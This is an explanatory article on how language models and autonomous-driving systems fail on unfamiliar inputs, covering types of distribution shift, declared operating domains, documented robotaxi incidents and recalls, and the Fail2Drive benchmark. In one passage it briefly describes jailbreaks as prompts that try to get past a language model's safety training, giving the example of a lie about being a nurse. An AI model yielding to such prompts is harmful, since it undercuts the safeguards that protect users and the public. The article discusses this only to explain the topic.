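# How Language Models and Self-Driving Systems Fail on Unfamiliar Inputs

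## What it means for an input to be out of distribution

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. An input is out of distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, if the process that produced those examples would rarely or never produce it. Models often do well on familiar inputs and fail on unfamiliar ones. This problem occurs throughout machine learning, and it matters a good deal for language models, which produce text, and for the models that perceive the road and plan the path of an autonomous vehicle.

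### How the two kinds of system work

A conventional driving system, or driving stack, is a chain of programs. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. A perception stage uses these signals to detect vehicles and people, label parts of the image as road or pavement, and track each object from frame to frame. A prediction stage estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. A planner chooses a path, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Each stage has a clear job, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the connections between stages are weak. A perception module may score well on a detection measure that has little to do with good planning, and the planner works from a summary that has lost part of what the sensors recorded.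 *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) adds that errors accumulate from one stage to the next.

End-to-end models learn the whole mapping from sensor data to a trajectory. Many learn by imitating human drivers in recorded traffic. Some also use reinforcement learning in a simulator, with rewards for good driving and penalties for bad. Early versions mapped camera images directly to steering commands. Guan and colleagues point out that current ones often keep maps and object representations inside the model, and that they count as end-to-end because the whole model is trained to improve the final plan.

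Waymo, a robotaxi company, describes such a system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model that also takes images as input, handles slower judgements about meaning. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, turning around may be the right move even if the lanes are clear. A decoder combines the two signals into predictions and a trajectory, and a separate onboard layer checks that trajectory. Firms disagree about how much of this structure to keep. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that such purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar. The approaches differ less than this dispute suggests,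 because Waymo's commercial fleet also runs on a foundation model (a large, broadly trained model that developers then adapt) that was trained end to end, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

A language model learns a simpler task, which is to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Developers train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. For a text split into tokens x₁, …, x_T, training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the sum over t of log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}). To generate text, the model picks a next token, appends it and repeats.

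Two later stages turn this text predictor into an assistant. In fine-tuning, developers continue training it on a smaller set of prompts with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Each stage has its own range of inputs, so a language model has several training distributions, and a prompt can resemble the inputs from one stage but not the others.

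### The training distribution and the standard shifts

The training distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of input x and correct answer y in the process that produced the training data. In use, the pairs come from a distribution q(x, y). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines "no shift" as equality between p and q, and any difference is a distribution shift. A shift is a property of a whole stream of inputs, such as the photographs taken over a winter, while a single input, such as one photograph of a blizzard, can be out of distribution (OOD).

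The joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x)p(y|x) = p(y)p(x|y). Changing one factor while the other factor in the same product stays fixed gives the three standard kinds of shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) summarizes them.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Driving | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | p(x), how often each input occurs | The right answer to each input | A vision model learned from daytime images and the car drives at night | A model learned from standard spelling and its users write in dialect |
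| Label, or prior probability | p(y), how often each answer is right | What inputs with a given answer look like | Cyclists are 2% of roadside figures in the training city and 20% in the next one | After a faulty batch of goods, complaints go from a tenth to half of the messages a model sorts |
| Concept | The right answer to a given input | p(x) | A city bans right turns on red; the junction looks the same | A software library renames a function; the old answer to the same question is now wrong |

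The night-driving case comes from Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*.

Label shift can change the best guess for an image even when each class looks the same as before. In the cyclist example, suppose a certain blurred silhouette appears in 30% of cyclist images and 3% of pedestrian images. In the training city, the probability that the blur is a cyclist is 0.02 × 0.30 / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.03), or about 17%, so "pedestrian" is the better guess. In the new city, where cyclists are more common, the same calculation gives about 71%, so the better guess is "cyclist".

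Terminology in the field is inconsistent. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" to mean a change in p(y|x), while Hodge and colleagues use it for label and concept shift together. Other writers reserve it for new categories, such as a fox presented to a model trained only on cats and dogs. Real changes also span more than one row of the table. Winter, for example, alters what the camera records, reduces the number of cyclists and lowers the right speed for a given bend. Critics have argued that neither covariate shift nor label shift alone is sufficient for common tasks, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses a type of shift that includes both.

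A shift in p(x) alone can substantially change a model's score. Suppose a detector is right on 99% of images in clear weather and on 80% in snow. If snowy images make up a share s of the total, overall accuracy is 0.99(1 − s) + 0.80s, which gives 98.9% with 0.5% snow and 93.3% with 30% snow. The model and its accuracy in each kind of weather are the same in both cases. Per 10,000 images, the first mix yields about 110 errors, 10 of them in snow, and the second yields 670, of which 600 are in snow.

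In subpopulation shift, the groups in the data stay the same and only their proportions change. *Contextures* (2025) argues that studying this kind of shift is enough for foundation models, because developers rarely apply them to a completely new distribution without fine-tuning them first. This seems to overlook public chatbots, where users type whatever they like and nobody fine-tunes the model beforehand. Reweighting the training data also cannot add a group that was missing from it, because that group's proportion stays at zero under any weight.

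Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes snow as a spectrum from a light dusting to a whiteout, with snow-covered surfaces, icy patches and roadside snowbanks, so a single figure of 80% would itself be an average over very different conditions. By then the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, while its fully autonomous total was over 100 million miles.

### Rare, hard, ambiguous and adversarial inputs

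Rarity is the easiest of these to confuse with being out of distribution, because the definition mentions it. The definition refers to rarity in the training data, which can differ from rarity in the world. Overturned lorries are rare on the road, but a developer can train a model on ten thousand simulated ones, which gives it plenty of examples to learn from. Double-decker buses are common in London, but training data collected in Phoenix may not include a single image of one.

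The phrase "long tail" refers to the many situations in the world that are each rare but together common. If 10,000 kinds of odd event each occur once in a million miles, a car meets one of them every hundred miles on average, and a fleet that drives a million miles a week meets 10,000 a week. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025) describes long-tailed scenarios as infrequent, safety-critical events or as occurrences that the training data represent too thinly, which does not separate rarity in the world from rarity in the data. The two often coincide in driving, because a developer who only records ordinary traffic collects few rare events. A developer who searches for rare events can make them common in the training data even though they remain rare on the road.

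A hard input is one that models tend to get wrong, for whatever reason, and it can be familiar. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a model may consistently mispredict certain samples in its own training set. An ambiguous input, by contrast, does not contain enough information to settle on one answer. For example, "Meet me at the bank" has two readings no matter how much text a model has learned from. In the notation above, p(y|x) is spread over several answers, and more examples of the same kind will not concentrate it on one.

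An input is adversarial if somebody chose it to cause an error. Examples include a sticker on a stop sign and a jailbreak, which is a prompt that tries to get past a language model's safety training. Adversarial inputs may or may not be unfamiliar. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) treats jailbreak prompts as a form of OOD input. That fits a prompt in scrambled characters reasonably well, but it fits less well when the jailbreak is a plausible lie, in ordinary English, about being a nurse.

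### Where the definition strains

The definition also covers a lorry lying on its side, which is a covariate change because a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar pose. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests VLMs partly on such cases, in which a common object appears in a form that distorts or removes the usual cues. The other main kind of case in the test is an object that is present in the picture but has little to do with its main subject.

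A related but harder case is a new combination of familiar things. Stop signs and flatbed trucks are both common, but a stop sign lying on a moving flatbed truck may appear nowhere in the training data. The probability of each part is high, but the probability of the pair is close to zero, so the scene is OOD if the definition is read literally. Read that way, however, the definition covers nearly every input described in enough detail. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, and most of the sensible ones have never occurred before. Someone has to decide which differences count before applying the definition, because p(x, y) doesn't specify them.

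The third case is a familiar scene that calls for an action the system hasn't practised. Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street. The training recordings contain many such scenes, and the human driver nearly always waited. This time the van has broken down, and the car has to reverse a hundred metres to the last junction. A check on the input alone will miss this case, because only the pairing of view and action is unfamiliar.

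Whether a situation is out of distribution depends heavily on what x includes. If x includes ten minutes of history, the long wait itself becomes unusual. Guan and colleagues give an everyday example of why the choice of input matters. One view of a junction can require a left turn, a right turn or neither, depending on the route, so designers included the navigation command in the model's input. A car's own actions can also carry it out of distribution. Guan and colleagues describe how a model that imitates human drivers can make a small error, arrive in a position that those drivers rarely occupied, and make a larger error there.

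*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that distribution shift for language models involves more than a change in the inputs, and that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data but still fail when the goals, the interaction protocol or hidden assumptions change. For example, "Clean up this folder" is a familiar request, but the right response depends on whether the model is in a chat window, where it can only give advice, or is an agent with permission to delete files.

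### Declared domains and web-trained models

Vehicle makers have one advantage here, which is that they write down their system's operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the engineering standard SAE J3016, defines this as the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), a filing with a Californian regulator, covers all roadway types, speed limits and hours within a mapped area, including in rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has accumulated widely on the roadway, and says the system can bring itself to a "minimal risk condition" if it meets something outside its limits. Other firms have claimed much less. In California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, WeRide's entry listed daytime driving in San Jose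 and Santa Clara, at up to 50 mph, in weather no worse than light rain or similar conditions.

Regulators are making such declarations routine. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules require a manufacturer to describe geographic limits, road characteristics, weather, lighting and the surrounding traffic, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* by the law firm Sidley.

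An outsider can check whether a car is within its ODD by looking at its surroundings. But the ODD is a commitment about where the car will operate, which is different from the distribution its models learned from. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for the European market. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not learn the sign from only a few training images. A model can also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings its developers chose.

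A broader declared operational design domain (ODD) includes more unfamiliar situations. Waymo's ODD excludes little besides heavy snow and ice. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions a police officer's hand signals at a collision when discussing situations "far outside" the standard training data, but nothing in the company's ODD filing excludes that scene. The standard in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* gives a level 5 system, which can drive everywhere, an unlimited ODD, so its declaration excludes nothing.

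People can type anything into a general-purpose language model, and its training text covers so much that the boundary between in and out of distribution has become blurry, according to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026). Lin and colleagues observe that most mainstream VLMs are closed or release only their parameters, so outsiders cannot inspect the training distribution, which makes the boundary even harder to locate. Vehicle companies do not generally open their driving data either, but they at least declare conditions that others can observe. The two kinds of system are also becoming less distinct. Waymo trained its driving VLM using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and so took on some of the same uncertainty about what the model's training data contains.

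*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) argues that if part of the test data was in the pretraining data, a drop in score reflects the gap between the test data and everything the model learned from, rather than the gap between the test data and the training set the experimenters had in mind. Using newer test data does not fix this. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) used product reviews and medical-diagnosis cases collected after 2021, but conceded that they might not be out of distribution because both kinds of text are common online. A late date shows that the model has not trained on that exact text, but it may still have trained on many similar texts.

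Researchers have found partial ways around this, each with a drawback. One is to control the training data completely. *At the Edge of Understanding* uses models trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-4, which should contain essentially no typing errors. Typos are then new to the model, and the experimenters can set the size of the shift by choosing what percentage of words to misspell. The drawback is that the finding concerns a toy model.

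Lin and colleagues also tested large models but used a different definition. They used models that score how well a picture matches a caption, selected picture-object pairs that those models flagged as anomalous, and had people check the result, which gave about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. They report negligible overlap in meaning between this set and the training corpora of open vision-language models. The method is still somewhat circular, because pictures that are difficult for one group of models become the "unfamiliar" set on which another group does badly, so "unfamiliar" starts to mean "hard". The overlap check reasonably addresses this concern, but only for models whose training data are open.

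### Distance, frequency and novel combinations

Nobody can compute p(x, y) for a web-trained model, so researchers use things they can measure, usually distance. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, called its features, and many novelty scores measure unfamiliarity by how far a new input's features are from those of the training data. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version. It considers all the models in some class that agree exactly on the training data, and measures how far their predictions can diverge at a distance δ from that data. This divergence is zero at δ = 0 and grows with δ.

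That is a worst case. *Into the danger zone* (2026) examines error bounds that add a distance term to the error on familiar data. It finds these bounds meaningful only for small shifts, whereas real models often generalise much better than the bounds imply.

Distance from the training data also depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) measured the share of test points that lay inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains every training point. With coordinates that kept 99% of the variance, the share ranged from 46.0% to 99.6% across datasets. On one dataset, using all 14 original features cut the share to 1.3% for the same test points.

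The strongest evidence against using distance from the training data to define "out of distribution" comes from *Exactness at Inference* (2026), which tested a function that repeats with a fixed period. The training data covered 61% of one period, so it determined the answer for any far-off input that landed in the covered part after subtracting whole periods. This was true of 56.3% of the far-off inputs, but a detector that measured distance to the nearest training point abstained on all the far-off inputs. The answerable ones were also farther from the training data on average than the others (1.16 against 0.82). This is one artificial function, and few road scenes follow such a regular rule, but arithmetic and much of grammar do. The reverse error, treating an input as familiar because it is close to a training example when its answer is different, is easy to produce in language, where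 "take this with food" and "never take this with food" differ by one word.

A more direct method is to count. If the training corpus is open, a researcher can search it for the words or facts in a question and call the question unfamiliar if they seldom appear. This isn't possible for most leading models, because their corpora are closed. Even a perfect count can mislead when the model has learned a general rule or when the corpus words the same fact differently. For example, there are nearly 10¹⁶ ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, so hardly any specific sum will be in any corpus, but a model that has learned to add doesn't need to have seen it. A high count also doesn't show that the model learned the right thing from the examples, since it may have learned a shortcut, a cue that happens to go with the right answer.

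Under the last candidate definition, novelty of combination, an input is out of distribution if it combines familiar parts in a way that the training data did not. This covers the stop sign on the truck, which a count of the parts would miss. But the definition requires an agreed list of parts. Road scenes divide fairly naturally into objects and positions, while it is much less clear what the parts of a legal argument are. Most new combinations are also harmless. A purple van outside a bakery may be unprecedented, but it does not change how the car should drive.

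All of these measures depend only on the input x, so they miss changes in the correct output for the same input. If a city bans right turns on red, a self-driving car that still makes them is breaking the law, even though the junction is no farther from the training data than before, is just as frequent there, and contains no new combination of parts.

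## How self-driving systems fail in unfamiliar situations

Several of the best-documented failures of driverless cars happened in scenes that looked fairly ordinary. The sensors detected the hazard, such as a bus or water, but the software then wrongly predicted what would happen next or responded badly. The evidence comes mainly from two American agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, and manufacturers that recall a vehicle or its software must file a report with it describing the defect. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual incidents. The recall reports give useful detail about what the cars did, but the explanations in them are the manufacturers' own. Outsiders can only estimate how unfamiliar a situation was to the software, because they don't have access to the training data.

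### Uber in Tempe and the Cruise bus collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The NTSB's final report, published in 2019, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between labeling her a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it didn't recognize that she was crossing. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings. It also delayed emergency braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

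The failure therefore began in perception and spread to prediction and braking. Although a person wheeling a bicycle across a dark road is somewhat unusual, it is common for people to cross away from crossings, and Uber's engineers could have planned for this without any training data.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a purer failure of prediction in March 2023, when one of its driverless cars ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. NHTSA (2023) describes the defect, which affected 300 units, as inaccurate prediction of how articulated vehicles move. According to the company's account, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *GM's Cruise Recalls 300 AVs After San Francisco Bus Crash*, the car perceived both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus began to slow down. The software kept predicting the bus's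 motion from the hidden front section's expected movement, and the car braked too late. According to the part of the filing that InsideEVs quotes, the error occurred only if the bus also slowed down close to the car within a few seconds of the front section disappearing from view.

Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, gives a different account in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She writes that Cruise blamed a model that guessed where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected lidar data that had located it correctly. If so, perception also failed, at the point where the software combines data from its sensors. The filing probably deserves more weight because it is the more direct source and describes the sequence of events more specifically. In both accounts, the sensors detected the bus, but the software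 favored a prediction over the sensor data.

Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, where Cruise had its headquarters, but it was rare for one to brake just after its front section was hidden from view. The collision was a new combination of familiar things. Prediction can also fail when nothing rare is in view. Cummings describes a crash in June 2022 in which a Cruise car turning left predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although that car was going too fast to do so. The Cruise car stopped in the middle of the junction, and the other car hit it.

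### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of such a bus from a side street. It stopped at first, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the agency's investigation. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. The agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

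Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The features were older, but Waymo reports that they produced this behaviour only after the August release.

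Detection worked here, since the car had already stopped or was stopping for the bus. Prediction failed, and the car made things worse by ranking "don't impede" above "stay put" when it chose an action. It is hard to call the situation unfamiliar, because the road scene was the same as in July and the model had changed. From the outside, a faulty update can look like a failure on unfamiliar inputs, so a list of incidents cannot show how often each occurs.

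Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour, issued between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Violations were presumably more frequent, because a citation requires a witness or a camera.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, but the school-bus violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five violations in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the fix. Schools had recorded 19 violations in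 Austin and six in Atlanta. The agency has not yet concluded that the remedy was inadequate. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

One incident after the fix had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading pupils. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", although the lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and the car drove past.

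The software had low confidence about a fairly ordinary scene, so its fallback referred the question to a person, who answered incorrectly. A better prediction model would not have corrected that answer. NHTSA found that most incidents came after the fix, which could therefore mean that the fix failed, that other faults led to the same violation, or both.

### Freeway work zones, police signals and floods

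In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six of them, in Phoenix, did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. The other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area, drove between cones marking a closed lane. In June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

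Recognition clearly failed in Phoenix. Waymo's explanation for the Bay Area uses "and/or", so some cars there may have recognised the closure and entered anyway. Freeway roadworks are common, but Waymo's driving data may have contained few examples, since EVWire notes that the company only began offering highway rides in November 2025. All seven Bay Area cars made the mistake on a single day, and five of the six in Phoenix did so on another. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a layout that causes one car to fail may well cause the next to fail too.

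The June remedy improved the cars' recognition of work zones, gave those zones higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. All the cars had it by 29 June. Waymo still recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide. It filed a new recall for closed lanes and was still working on a remedy in late November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. Its public description, that a car "may enter and continue driving" in a closed lane, does not identify which stage failed.

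In a related incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake a rolling road block and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In a rolling road block, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by the manoeuvre the first time, as a newcomer to California, but slowing down and staying behind the police. This is one of the better candidates for a truly unfamiliar situation because, although police cars and flashing lights are familiar, a driver has to infer the meaning of the weaving from the circumstances, and few recorded drives will contain it. The car probably misinterpreted what the police intended, which would be a failure of prediction, though Waymo has not published a detailed account.

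Waymo's second recall that week concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand, which the company had already described as far outside standard training data. The recall followed a collision in which the car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. The car had evidently detected the officer and read the signal, but it seems to have lost track of an instruction that still applied, which would put the fault between perception and planning. The Cruise collision also began when something important went out of sight for a few seconds. Long recordings in which officers disappear and come back may help more with this problem than individual images of officers.

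Floods led to a separate recall of 3,791 vehicles in May 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an empty car that reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that this happened in San Antonio after severe weather.

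This is the clearest case of the software choosing the wrong action, because it had already flagged the danger. Deep water on a fast road is rare, and human drivers in recorded traffic mostly avoid it, so training data may contain few examples of the right response. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This restriction helps the cars avoid floodwater but does not improve how they respond to it.

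In every case with a detailed account except the Phoenix ramp signs, the car had detected the person, vehicle or water that mattered before it made its mistake. Better cameras would not have fixed these failures. Uber's system and perhaps Cruise's also mishandled their sensor data.

### What the crash rates measure

Waymo's overall safety figures are very good. Rivers cites the company's September 2026 claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that around the time of the December 2025 recall, the company's figures were 91% fewer serious-injury incidents and 80% fewer injury-causing crashes. These comparisons are Waymo's own and depend on how it estimates the human rate for similar driving, but the estimate would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. If the true human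 rate were half of Waymo's estimate, a 95% reduction would shrink to 90%.

A self-driving car can have a low overall crash rate despite serious weakness in unfamiliar situations, because nearly all of its miles are familiar. For example, a car might have one twentieth of the human crash rate on 99.9% of its miles and ten times the human rate on the remaining 0.1%. If humans crash equally often on both, the car's overall rate is 0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 10, or about 0.06 of the human rate. The company could truthfully report 94% fewer crashes, only one percentage point below the figure without the bad 0.1%.

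Many of the incidents above don't count toward the crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault in its 2025 recall or from the closed lanes in autumn 2026. A regulator has good reason to worry about a car that drives past children getting off a bus, even if it has hit nobody so far. Human drivers do this too. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

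Crashes also happen in familiar situations. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, the child had crossed quickly from between stopped vehicles, and the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked. Pedestrians emerging from between vehicles are a well-known hazard. The investigations are still open, but sight lines and stopping distance seem likelier to have mattered than a gap in the training data.

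### How Fail2Drive measures the effect of an unfamiliar scene

Road incidents rarely come with a comparison case, so nobody knows whether the Cruise car would have braked in time for a rigid bus in the same position. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) makes this kind of comparison possible in simulation. It uses CARLA, the most common simulator in driving research, to run closed-loop tests, in which the model's actions affect its next inputs. Earlier CARLA benchmarks mostly reused scenarios from the models' training, so a high score could reflect memorization.

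Fail2Drive has 200 routes in 100 pairs. One route in each pair uses standard CARLA content. The other has the same location and traffic settings but adds an unfamiliar element from one of 17 new scenario classes. The routes are short, 219 metres on average, so that each failure has an identifiable cause. Fail2Drive forbids training on the new scenarios but allows general pretraining on other data.

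The classes fall into four categories:

- **Slowing or stopping** for a familiar reason in an unfamiliar form, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, a defaced stop sign or a braking car with no brake lights.
- **Steering around** an unfamiliar obstacle, such as a car parked at an odd angle or roadworks with some of the usual equipment missing.
- **New behaviour**, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or following people who are walking in the lane.
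- **Distractions** that call for no reaction, such as roadworks on the other side of the road or a picture of a child on a bus stop.

The success rate is the share of routes that a model completes properly, and the driving score gives partial credit. The benchmark combines the two scores in a harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is zero if either score is zero. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models three times each with different random seeds. In the table, the success rates cover all routes, and the last four columns give the relative change in the harmonic mean from familiar to unfamiliar routes.

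| Model | Input | Success, familiar | Success, unfamiliar | Slowing or stopping | Steering around | New behaviour | Distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −10.3% | −1.4% | −30.6% | +3.6% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | +4.6% | +84.2% | −67.9% | −4.7% |
| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | −9.6% | +47.9% | −34.0% | −8.4% |
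| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −5.6% | −27.1% | −46.6% | +4.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera, in a VLM | 79.3% | 55.0% | −9.0% | −32.2% | −64.2% | −5.9% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −7.8% | −30.6% | −43.9% | −2.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −6.2% | −44.4% | −59.7% | −13.7% |

The success rate fell for every model, by a relative 22.8% on average. Average success went from about 63% of familiar routes to about 48% of unfamiliar ones. The large gains for UniAD and Orion in steering around obstacles mean little, because both models did badly on the familiar versions too. UniAD's 84% gain took its score from about 7 to 13 out of 100. For this reason, Gerstenecker and colleagues based their closer analysis on the four strongest models, HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. The average drops for these four were 7.2% in slowing or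 stopping, 33.6% in steering around obstacles and 53.6% in new behaviour.

Models that did well on familiar routes did not necessarily drop less on unfamiliar ones. PlanT 2.0 had the highest score on familiar routes but the largest overall drop, and it scored below TransFuser++ on the unfamiliar routes. SimLingo, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, dropped more than HiP-AD, the other strong camera-based model. Pretraining on images and text therefore does not guarantee robustness, but the two models' designs are too different for this one comparison to isolate its effect.

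### Walls, missing cones and a car that wasn't there

The worst result came from a large wall across the road. In four of the five cases, the wall showed a full-size photograph of a road. In the fifth, it was presumably brick, the benchmark's only other design. The correct response was to stop and wait 60 seconds for the wall to disappear. All four strong models fell from a harmonic mean of about 100 on the familiar routes to 0. SimLingo, for example, planned a path along the road in the photograph and correctly identified a vehicle pictured there.

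The photograph probably disguised the wall in the camera images, but models with other inputs hit the wall too. TransFuser++ also has lidar, which detects a flat surface whatever picture is on it, and PlanT 2.0 receives no images at all. A more general problem was that the training scenarios had only shown obstacles that a car could get past, so none of the models had learned to stop and wait.

The results on completely blocked roads support this explanation. Trucks, vans or hay bales filled the whole width of the road, with no visual trick involved. In one example, TransFuser++ correctly perceived a vehicle in front of it and still planned to drive at full speed. This is close to what happened at the flooded road in San Antonio, although the real car slowed down. PlanT 2.0 did worst on these routes, with a drop of 69.5%. The simulator gave it the exact position of every object, so perception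 cannot be the only weak stage.

The roadworks tests suggest that some models had learned to change lanes in response to particular objects that usually accompany a blockage. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 on standard CARLA roadworks, but 0 when the experimenters removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign standing in the lane. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. SimLingo, which uses only a camera, fell from 76 to 56. The lane was still blocked in these tests. A model that relies on such a shortcut can fail when roadworks look different from CARLA's.

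PlanT 2.0 also reacted to obstacles that were not in its way. It swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line, apparently because the mailbox stood where a roadworks cone normally would. It treated roadworks beside its lane as if they were in its path. One shortcut can therefore cause a model both to miss real obstacles and to avoid harmless ones.

SimLingo can describe its driving in words, which gives some insight into its failures. When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, it often described a car or cyclist that did not exist and planned to follow it. It was right to plan to slow down, but it came too close and hit the pedestrians in 87% of cases when they paused. Its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7. It had learned in training to follow slow vehicles, and it seems to have treated the pedestrians as the most similar thing it knew how to respond to.

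Some failures began in perception. When unfamiliar obstacles blocked the lane, the four models scored between 11 and 23. In one example, the obstacle was clearly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the model's detector did not mark any object there. Perception errors weren't always harmful. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often detected an oddly parked car as facing the usual way, but sometimes still drove around it.

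### What transferred, and the limits of the simulation

The models coped well with many of the changes. Three of the four strong models were unaffected by textures that partly covered stop signs. SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of these scenarios, but it still recognised the signs and was penalised for stopping too far from the line. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD responded better to deer and zebras, whose long legs look something like a pedestrian's, than to pigs and crocodiles. So the models could generalise beyond individual CARLA objects when the size and posture stayed similar and the right action was one they already knew. Slowing down for something ahead transferred much better than steering around it.

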